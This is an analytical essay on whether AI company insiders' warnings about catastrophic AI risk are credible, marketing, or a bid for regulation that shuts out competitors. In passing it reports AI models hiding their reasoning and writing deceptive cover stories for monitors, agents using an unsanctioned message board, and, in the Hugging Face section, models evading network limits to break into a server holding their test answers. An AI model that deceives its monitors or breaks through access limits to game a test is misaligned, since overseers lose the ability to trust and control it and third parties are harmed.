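Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. If he gets one, some MPs will be able to check METR's reasoning, but the public will have to decide whether to trust those MPs.

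### Staff doubts about unreleased models

In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

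Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Employees with direct knowledge of the models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company disputed in its reply that staff have the doubts Mills described.

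Two dozen sources are a lot for a story like this, and it is unlikely that they all invented the same worry. But they are anonymous, some work outside the two companies, and "many employees" could mean most of the staff or a vocal tenth. Employees who are content with the models also had less reason to talk to a reporter.

Outsiders can check part of the insiders' account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can read the proof, so the claim that the hidden models are very powerful doesn't depend on staff testimony alone. The claim that these models are hard to control rests on tests that outsiders haven't seen.

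Outsiders can even find it hard to tell whether a company has acted on such doubts. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written question and answer in the House of Commons, a Conservative MP asked about a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next frontier model. The minister did not confirm or deny that Anthropic had made that decision.

### Which claims access helps with

Access helps insiders most in reporting what a model did in a test. It helps less in judging whether safety work is adequate, even less in predicting what the next model will do, and least in estimating the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years.

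An honest insider could hardly be mistaken about what a model did in a test, because the person who ran the test saw the result and colleagues can look at the records. For example, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board. The insider could still be mistaken about why they did it. Mills's sources say that advanced models show less of their reasoning than earlier ones did, so the tester may have to guess at the cause like anyone else.

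Staff can know how many people work on safety, which tests the company skipped, and whether it overrode an objection to meet a deadline. But to say whether the safety work is adequate, they also have to judge whether it is good enough for models more capable than any they have studied. Mills's sources work with much of the same evidence but disagree about whether the problem is fixable.

Outside reviewers have less information than insiders. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Such reviewers can find flaws in the company's argument, but they will struggle to notice facts the company left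 out.

Staff can predict the next model's abilities better than outsiders can if it is already in training, because they can see its early results. They lose much of this advantage when predicting the model after that, which nobody has seen. According to Mills, recent breakthroughs at both companies shocked their own researchers. That should make a listener less confident in insiders' predictions, but it doesn't suggest the predictions are too alarming, since these researchers seem to have expected too little progress. Insiders' forecasting records are a better guide to their accuracy than their job titles.

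Cotra's "naive extrapolation" from METR's finding implies superintelligence within a year. She made it without seeing the redacted evidence, and anyone who accepts the published estimate could repeat it. An insider who extrapolates similarly may have better data about the past year but must still assume that the trend will continue.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that people then lose control of it, and a 30% chance that everyone dies if they do. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of extinction by this route. If she then learns from insiders that research has sped up, and raises the 40% to 60%, her estimate rises to 9%.

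Private information caused that large change. Hubinger might also persuade her to change the 50%, since he knows how alignment research is going. But the 30% depends on things like how governments would respond and whether anyone could survive somewhere, and working at Anthropic gives him little special knowledge of those.

Christiano himself seems to have been less sure about the later steps. In September, Axios quoted him as expecting people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it before alignment is more robust, but he wrote only that "most people could die" if that happens.

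Axios noted that people inside an AI company can use "a 10% chance of doom" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If Hubinger meant his figure that way, a listener would be wrong to treat it like an engineer's estimate of how often a part fails. She would also be wrong to replace it with Huang's view that the alarm is excessive, because Huang hasn't measured the risk either.

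### Seeing only part of a company

Most insiders see much less of their company's work than outsiders might assume. Coxon worked on pretraining and Hubinger leads alignment research, so each would have to rely on colleagues for much of what he knows about the other's work. METR needed eleven weeks and data from across Anthropic to estimate how fast the company was improving its models, and its estimates still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. A researcher who says everything is moving twice as fast may be describing only his own team's progress.

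Staff also see only part of what informs their bosses' decisions. An engineer may know that the company released a model over his objections but not know what other advice the executives had. Executives have a wider view but may have little direct contact with the tests, and several employees told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are. A warning deserves more weight when people from different teams, who have seen different things, describe the same problem.

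Even an executive who can see everything at one company usually can't see its rivals' unreleased models, and a forecast about AI as a whole has to cover those too.

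## The case that warnings advertise the product

Many critics see an insider's warning as an advertisement rather than a report of what the speaker has seen. A machine that could kill everyone would have to be extraordinarily capable, and one that could outmaneuver every government could presumably also do a company's routine work. So anyone who believes the warning also comes to believe that the product is very capable, and may buy it or invest in the company that makes it.

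The technology journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, calls this "doom marketing". People with very different politics make the same charge. James Lewis, writing for the Washington think tank CSIS in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, says companies use the public's taste for apocalypse to get attention, and he worries that the fear will lead to rules that stifle economies. Richard Seymour, whose essay ran in a socialist magazine, objects that the same talk justifies spending a huge share of society's resources on AI.

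### Criti-hype

*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Seymour's essay in Jacobin, came out eight days after Coxon resigned. It uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined and defined as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a reporter who warns that a chatbot will soon put every lawyer out of work has accepted the seller's claim that the chatbot can do a lawyer's job. The reporter then passes that claim on to readers who would have ignored an advertisement, including some who run law firms and may buy the chatbot.

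Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. His claim is about the effect of their words, so proof of their sincerity wouldn't refute it.

A profitable warning is weaker evidence only if the profit influences what people say or who gets heard. This could happen without anyone lying if a company lets staff voice fears that help it and discourages those that hurt it. Seymour hints at this when he describes Hubinger's post as officially sanctioned.

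Seymour also argues that the supposed danger rests on a confusion. Researchers say that a model has a "goal" because that description predicts how it behaves in tests, much as someone might say a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees. In the extinction story, the goal is a real cause inside the machine, which could produce further goals such as avoiding being switched off. Seymour thinks criti-hype exploits the shift from the first meaning to the second.

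His example is the July attack on Hugging Face, which he discusses in *The extinction pitch* (2026), a republished version of the essay. OpenAI had relaxed its models' refusals so that it could measure their hacking skill, and connected them to software that let them act on their own. The models inferred that a Hugging Face server held the answers to their test, got around the limits on their network access and broke in. Seymour says that OpenAI had built a system to hack and then controlled it sloppily, and that nothing went rogue.

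Even in his account, the models got past their restrictions and broke into another company. His point about goals doesn't make them safe, since a thermostat with a faulty sensor can overheat a house without wanting anything. But it does support the charge that warnings advertise the product, because "our AI escaped" makes the product sound more impressive than "we ran a test carelessly."

### Doom trolling and its rewards

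In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a report on AI systems that could design their own successors. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls such publicity "doom trolling" and compares the report to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that the company could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed.

Newport argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work immediately and put everything they have into stopping their rivals. If they don't, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He finds it morally indefensible either to keep working despite believing the warnings or to issue them without believing them. Only the second gives a listener a reason to doubt the warning, because in the first case the company is behaving terribly but is right about the danger.

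Some critics who make this complaint also question whether insiders believe their own warnings. In November 2026 Christiano, by then on OpenAI's board, said there was maybe a 20% chance that within a year AI would stop people from living normally, because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, asked why researchers who believe such things don't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls".

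Carrying on as normal is some evidence that a person isn't frightened, but how strong that evidence is depends on how a frightened person might act. Seymour gives an argument that many insiders offer, that if conscientious people don't build these systems, worse people will. Someone could accept that argument, or simply want the money, and still think the risk is 10%. The argument may be bad, and it is certainly convenient for those who make it, but people often act on bad and convenient arguments.

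Before the present dispute, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, listed the rewards for raising alarm about AI in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch. Frightening talk can interest investors, attract attention easily, burden competitors with regulation, and create business for firms that help others comply with it. It also lets speakers present themselves as saviors by promising that their own products, unlike their competitors', will be safe.

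Ng's account of how people come to exaggerate is more useful than the list. He has seen people make mild statements about AI's dangers, receive praise or attention, and become more alarmist. After a few steps they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have already said. Motivated belief can grow this way without anyone lying, and a listener could look for it by comparing a speaker's earlier statements with later ones.

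Ng also warned that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and said he prefers to argue about policies. He takes a side too, as he openly says he strongly favors open source, which he thinks the feared regulation would burden.

### What buyers and investors have to fear

An advertisement is supposed to make people want the product. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) imagines a salesman for the Cursed Microwave, which cooks perfectly but paralyzes its owner and the owner's family.

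If the warnings are a sales pitch, the public does seem to dislike it. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said development was too fast and only 8% said it was too slow. Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) and found this to be true in all five. Any effort by the companies to make AI popular was failing. But these figures don't show that the warnings caused the hostility, and data centers had already turned many Americans against the industry in the spring of 2026.

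Smith's microwave and Newport's truck would hurt the people who bought them, though, whereas extinction would hurt everyone. A business that pays for Claude gets the full benefit of it, and one more sale hardly changes the danger. An investor can likewise ignore extinction when she compares investments, because if AI kills everybody, her money would have been no safer in government bonds. For the outcomes that remain, the warning implies that AI will be enormously powerful.

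A warning can attract investors but also repel voters. This is a problem for the companies because voters can demand rules that cost investors money. Share prices slipped on 14 September when slower development looked more likely.

Talk of danger can also hurt a sale directly. Before SpaceX's planned share offering, which was expected to raise up to $75 billion, two former OpenAI employees and several nonprofits wrote to investors about "unpriced risks" at xAI, the AI company that SpaceX had bought. According to Encode AI, they argued that xAI's poor safety record could make it a liability. The letter concerned one company's failings, whereas a warning about AI in general leaves investors free to conclude that they should back the most careful developer, as Ng described.

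### The charge of distraction

Critics also charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centers and AI weapons, while executives get very rich. The complaint was already common in 2023, when *Nature*'s editors urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes that line to answer it.

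Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from the technology's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They worried much more about the immediate harms than about extinction, and reading about catastrophe did not make them worry less about those harms.

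This is good evidence about readers but weaker evidence about editors and legislators, who have a fixed number of pages and hearings to fill. It also predates the surge in coverage in September 2026. Merchant is sure that AI won't exterminate anyone, but he expects the extinction talk to help the movement against the industry. He thinks the message spread partly because people already disliked what the companies were doing.

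The charge that warnings are a distraction also assumes that the danger is small, which is the point in dispute. A fire alarm distracts everyone from a meeting, but they should be annoyed only if there is no fire. A critic needs a separate reason to think the danger is small before calling the warnings a distraction.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's stock market listing is the best test so far of the advertising theory. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) covered the company's filing of 26 October. On 19 November, Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion in its first day of trading.

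Critics had noted the financial motive well before then. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* compared Anthropic's warnings from January to May with its fundraising, and called Amodei's January essay "a pitch deck too". In June, Bode's *Selling You The End Of The World* predicted that doomsday claims would get louder as Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company approached their stock market listings.

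| 2026 | Warning | Money |
|---|---|---|
| January | Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology*, on five kinds of catastrophic risk | 17 days later, Anthropic raises $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion |
| May | Clark predicts that AI will probably be able to build a better version of itself by the end of 2028 | The same day, the Financial Times reports that Anthropic hopes to raise tens of billions more |
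| June | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* | Investors expect several AI listings |
| 8–12 September | Coxon resigns, Hubinger gives his estimate, and Amodei asks for slower development | Anthropic's listing is weeks away |
| 26 October | | Anthropic files to go public |
| 19 November | | Anthropic's shares begin trading |

Bode's prediction came true, which is a point in his favor. But someone who thought the models were becoming more dangerous would have predicted the same thing, and the attack on Hugging Face came between his article and the September warnings.

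The dates show that Anthropic had a motive and that years of warnings did not scare investors away. As Seymour notes, apocalyptic claims "haven't hurt their market valuations". But the dates can't show that the warnings raised Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic warned the public so often in 2026 that almost any fundraising would have followed a warning by a few weeks or months. A $30 billion deal also probably takes longer than 17 days to arrange, so many of the investors the January essay was supposedly aimed at may already have been in talks. And the company's models were improving quickly, which would interest investors whatever Amodei wrote.

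Anthropic also didn't choose all the dates. Coxon picked the day of his resignation, and Hubinger and Amodei then wrote during the controversy he had started. That controversy began with an attack on Anthropic, which counts against the view that the warnings were a campaign to sell its shares.

The timing of share price movements after the listing does not show what caused them. Mills's report that staff feared their own unreleased models appeared on 24 November. Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price within a week of the listing, as Fortune reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), and by 4 December they stood about 45% above it. Inferring causes from these dates would mean attributing both the fall and the rise to the staff's fears.

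Critics can also point to an amended filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A safety researcher would read that as a warning, but an investor could read it as a growth forecast. The statement shows how easily a warning can also advertise the product, though it isn't evidence of a marketing plan, because companies must disclose risks before they list. In this case outsiders could also consult METR's own estimate of the acceleration, published five days earlier.

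Some people who object to the listing think the danger is real. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) accuses the company of making pious claims about averting an apocalypse that its listing helps to bring closer.

### A worry older than the companies

In October, Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, replied to these charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He calls three theories clearly false: that the companies are hyping their product, that they are distracting from present harms, and that they are seeking regulation that shuts out competitors. He argues that independent experts are just as worried and that the plots would be "incredibly dumb", but his best evidence is historical.

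On 27 October 2013, Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest to warn of it, and several others. A 62-page record of the debate survives. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and Amodei had no job in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast interview, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said that he mainly worked on safety and hoped that organizations building AI could be made to cooperate as their number grew. His September 2026 proposal is recognizably the same idea.

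Alexander also quotes a New Yorker account of that period. Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who presented OpenAI's executives with a plan for a coalition of AI companies to avoid a catastrophic arms race. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. If Hedley's recollection is accurate, at least one executive with a strong interest in fundraising did not see the danger as a way to raise money in 2017.

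David Krueger, an AI researcher, made a similar point about the whole field to a Canadian parliamentary committee. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, he called the claim that the warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the concerns go back decades and he had worked in the field since before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. But he thinks they are mostly desperate, because they expect to build something that scares them within a few years and want somebody to defuse the race.

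This history is strong evidence against the idea that Amodei invented his fear to sell Claude. He also does well on the checks for motivated belief, because he held the view before he had a stake in it. The history is much weaker evidence against Seymour, who never alleged the plot that Alexander has refuted. Seymour accepts that the fear is sincere and thinks the warnings sell AI regardless.

A long-held belief also doesn't determine when or how loudly a person voices it. Suppose the mechanic has believed for ten years that a certain car model has bad brakes, and he puts up a large sign about it the week his new brake pads arrive. He is sincere, and the brakes may well be bad, but a driver who sees the sign shouldn't conclude that the brakes have recently changed. Similarly, a listener who hears more warnings before a share sale should be slow to infer that the danger has recently grown,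 unless the speaker points to something new, such as a break-in.

Warnings from AI leaders haven't steadily grown stronger, either. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, whose book argues for halting the race to superintelligence, points out that Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he talked about privacy, disinformation and jobs but didn't mention that threat. If he thought warning of extinction was good advertising, he missed a chance to use it before a very large audience.

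### Power and danger

A warning of extinction claims both that AI will be extremely powerful and that people will fail to control it. Under the advertising theory, a company has a reason to exaggerate the first claim but not the second, at least about its own product, because customers want powerful AI that they can control. A company using the strategy Ng describes would say that AI is dangerous and that its own engineers have the danger under control.

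Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is almost the opposite of advertising, and so is Coxon's complaint about both his employers. A wish to advertise explains these statements badly, so it gives a listener little reason to discount them, though Hubinger and Coxon could still be wrong.

The criticism applies better to Amodei's September essay. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that he wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. This is a frightening warning, but it is also a spectacular claim about what the technology will soon be able to do, and Amodei was about to sell shares in it. A listener can reasonably give the claim less weight for that reason. She can also wait until the following September, when she will know more about whether he was right.

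Claims about power are often easier to check than other claims, as with the Riemann proof. So the claims most suspected of being salesmanship are the ones for which listeners least need to rely on the seller's word.

Salesmanship about a machine's power still affects the estimate of extinction, because a less powerful machine is less likely to kill everyone. If the outsider in the earlier calculation decides that half of the increase in her estimated chance of superintelligence came from salesmanship, she should lower that chance from 60% to 50%, and her estimate of extinction falls from 9% to 7.5%.

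## The case that warnings help large firms keep out competitors

Other critics think that insiders address their warnings to legislators rather than customers. On this view, a company says that AI could kill everyone because it wants regulations that it can afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't. Rules that protect established firms in this way form a regulatory moat. For half a century, economists have studied why companies sometimes ask for rules that cost them money.

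### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that he didn't think regulators had to be corrupt for this to happen. If a few companies stand to make hundreds of millions of dollars from a change in environmental rules, they will fight for it, while each member of the public loses too little to notice. Regulatory capture is when an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, which can happen when it hears mostly from that industry.

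Stigler listed the favors an industry might want, including barriers against new firms and restrictions on substitute products. The board that regulated American airlines had not allowed one new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Butter producers wanted the government to suppress margarine.

Capture can also make rules weaker. *Regulatory Capture* gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, a US agency whose inspectors rubber-stamped reports on the companies they regulated. The Obama administration eventually abolished it. Lax inspection serves an industry, as barriers to entry do, but to get it a company has to lobby against tough rules instead of for them.

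Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a company can profit from a rule that binds it as well as its rivals. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to hire evaluators and publish risk reports, costing each one $5 million a year regardless of size.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $4 million |
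| Cost of complying | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 10% |
| Profit after the law | $1.995 billion | A loss of $1 million |

The small developer closes. If customers who paid it $30 million a year switch to the large developer, which keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, the large developer gains $12 million. After paying to comply, it is $7 million better off.

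Now suppose the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The small developer survives, and the large one loses $5 million. A company that grows past the threshold has to start paying, but the cost is only 1% of its revenue. So a reader who suspects that a law protects large firms from competitors should first check whom it exempts.

Anyone assessing this argument should also compare a rule's compliance cost with the other costs of entering the market. If a competitive frontier model costs $1 billion to train, a $5 million rule adds half a percent to that cost. A rule that makes companies wait months for permission to release a model could do much more damage, especially to a company that is running out of money.

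### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known account of how rules that keep out competitors win political support. Baptists in the American South had moral reasons for wanting a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers made money from it.

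A reader can sometimes tell from a rule's details which group it suits. A law that closes liquor shops but lets people drink at home is ideal for a bootlegger, who would lose his customers if the law stopped people from drinking.

R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, applies the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI with safety advocates as the Baptists, which would make the companies the bootleggers. But one person inside an AI company can be both. Amodei worried about superintelligence before he had a company to protect, and he now runs one that some kinds of regulation would help. Hubinger may want a rule for safety reasons and still profit from it through his shares.

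Yandle's theory doesn't cover whether the Baptists are right that drinking on Sundays is harmful, and the bootlegger's income doesn't show whether they are.

### The charge

David Sacks is the most prominent person to accuse Anthropic of trying to keep out competitors. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, summarized the accusation as it stood in August: Anthropic uses fear of AI to get strict regulation that only Anthropic can easily comply with, which would eliminate startups and open-source models as competitors. Sacks said an AI regulator would resemble the DMV, the American office where drivers queue for licenses, because models would wait in line for approval while China's developers carried on without the same constraints.

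The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly argues that only wealthy companies could afford mandatory independent testing. It also objects to Amodei's criticism of open-source (or open-weight) models, which anyone can download and run. These models could compete with Claude as margarine did with butter, since a business that runs a free model on its own computers may not need to pay for Claude.

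Kahn replied that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they face a lot of regulation that is probably easier for big chains to handle. The public is also better off with food safety rules than without them. His comparison shows that regulation doesn't have to eliminate competition. But opening a restaurant is cheap compared with training a frontier model, so the AI industry has far fewer competitors to lose.

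In September, the Associated Press asked what Anthropic and OpenAI had to gain from their warnings (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). It suggested that they wanted political victories before the midterm elections and money from their stock market listings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the agency that the companies appeared to be setting the terms for their own safety rules. Anthropic answered that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

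Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, said the leading companies were "creating a wall or a moat", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), another version of the report. He thinks the companies can block smaller competitors by presenting themselves as the safest choice for investors, and for firms such as Nvidia and Google that supply computing power. This could happen even if Congress passed no law, and an exemption for small companies wouldn't prevent it. This is only one analyst's reading of the companies' motives.

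*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), published in *AI & Society*, is the fullest philosophical treatment of this case. It defines capture as using economic or political power to enrich oneself unjustly through regulation. It argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture because the technology is complex, the stakes are high and a few large firms hold most of the power. It also describes the injustices that captured safety rules could create and finds weaknesses in existing proposals for preventing them. The paper gives legislators good reason for caution, but because its argument is about what could happen, it can't show that any particular warning was an attempt at capture.

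In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases, according to the summary by AIAL, their research group. Industry influence on AI policy is therefore easy to find in the news. But a company can try to influence a rule without succeeding, and it can push for a weaker rule as well as a stricter one.

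### What the companies did about actual bills

If the leading companies warn of catastrophe to keep out competitors, we would expect them to support strict laws and to want those laws to cover small competitors. Four American measures let us test this.

| Measure | Whom it covered | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it; Anthropic asked for amendments and was ambivalent |
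| California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Mainly frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | Developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models, later changed to a $500 million revenue threshold | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it, though OpenAI's president helped fund a campaign against its sponsor |
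| A proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, defeated in July 2025 | State laws, whatever the size of the company | Amodei opposed it; OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws |

SB 1047 is the hardest case to explain for the theory that warnings help large firms keep out competitors. The bill would have been the first binding AI safety law in the United States, it applied only to very expensive models, and three of the largest developers fought it. Lovely (2024) concluded in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* that most of the industry doesn't want regulation, despite its statements to the contrary. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, one of his reasons was that it exempted smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

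Critics of SB 1047 had a better argument about open models. The bill exempted small companies from its duties, but many of them build products on models that a larger company gives away. If fear of liability had stopped Meta from releasing its models, the small companies that built on them would have lost models they depended on.

Anthropic's record is mixed. In 2024 it asked legislators to remove the parts of SB 1047 that let the state act before any harm occurred. After they amended the bill, it told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In an August 2026 post on X, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had objected to the bill's threshold because it was too low. A company trying to keep out smaller competitors would be unlikely to object that a law covered too many of them.

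Amodei also said that SB 53 and SB 1047 completely exempted companies below their thresholds. This slightly overstates SB 53's exemption. A company with less than $500 million in revenue still has to publish a transparency report and disclose serious incidents if it trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, though few companies of that size can afford to train one.

He added that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, for example by asking for more rigorous tests of frontier models than of weaker ones. Lawfare also noted that he often says smaller companies should face fewer hurdles. The texts of the state laws support him on this point and do not fit Sacks's accusation well.

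The thresholds don't exempt Anthropic's large rivals, though. SB 53 requires companies to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic was already doing, so the law added almost no burden for Anthropic, while any competitor that wasn't doing so had to catch up. Anthropic's support for the bill may have been sincere, but a company acting only out of self-interest could also have supported it.

Amodei's opposition to the freeze on state laws can also be read in two ways. A critic could say he was protecting his company from smaller competitors, because fifty different sets of rules are harder for a startup to handle than for a large company. But the freeze would have spared his own company some rules, because it would have blocked frontier safety laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which apply mainly to the leading companies. The Senate rejected the freeze by 99 votes to 1.

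### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that followed Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) asked companies to do much more than publish a safety framework. His reasons for slowing down were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him how a large group of misaligned agents could behave. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, though he didn't ask them to stop training models.

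His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
- **Democratic coordination.** Leading companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
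- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei is sincere, a credit he does not give Altman or Musk. But he argues that every part of Amodei's plan to slow the AI race benefits Anthropic, which was winning when Amodei proposed it. Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic could stay independent. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earned, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earned the same, the money would come from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. He says bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

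Anthropic paid no salaries to the METR team that assessed it, but one member had turned down a job at the company, so the temptation Karpf describes is real.

The agreement to slow down raises a more serious economic problem, because competitors that agree to produce less usually gain at their customers' expense. Antitrust law restricts such agreements for this reason, and in June Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent a coordinated pause. Leading AI companies that slowed down together could save money on training and keep their relative positions.

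In August, Amodei wrote that pacing would hurt the leading companies' business interests and help challengers, because it would restrict only the best models. In September, he wrote that it would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both can be true if the leaders lose ground to challengers but not to one another. How much Anthropic would gain or lose depends on what is limited. A limit on how fast the best model may improve would help a distant competitor, but requiring every developer to pass the same slow tests would hurt that competitor.

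Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposed a federal law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reported that legislation had largely stalled but could move once Democrats took control of Congress in January. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that the proposals had been received coldly outside Anthropic. If the warnings were meant to secure federal rules that would protect large firms from competitors, they had not succeeded.

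### The leaked draft

A confidential draft bill is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted from Congress than the company's public essays. Anthropic's representatives had been showing the bill to congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

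Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the release, and no other agency could suspend the model's development or use, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The draft would also override some state AI laws.

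In June, Anthropic published a framework to accompany Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that the framework included a system for assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't shop for lenient ones. Anthropic also said at the time that Congress should override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strict.

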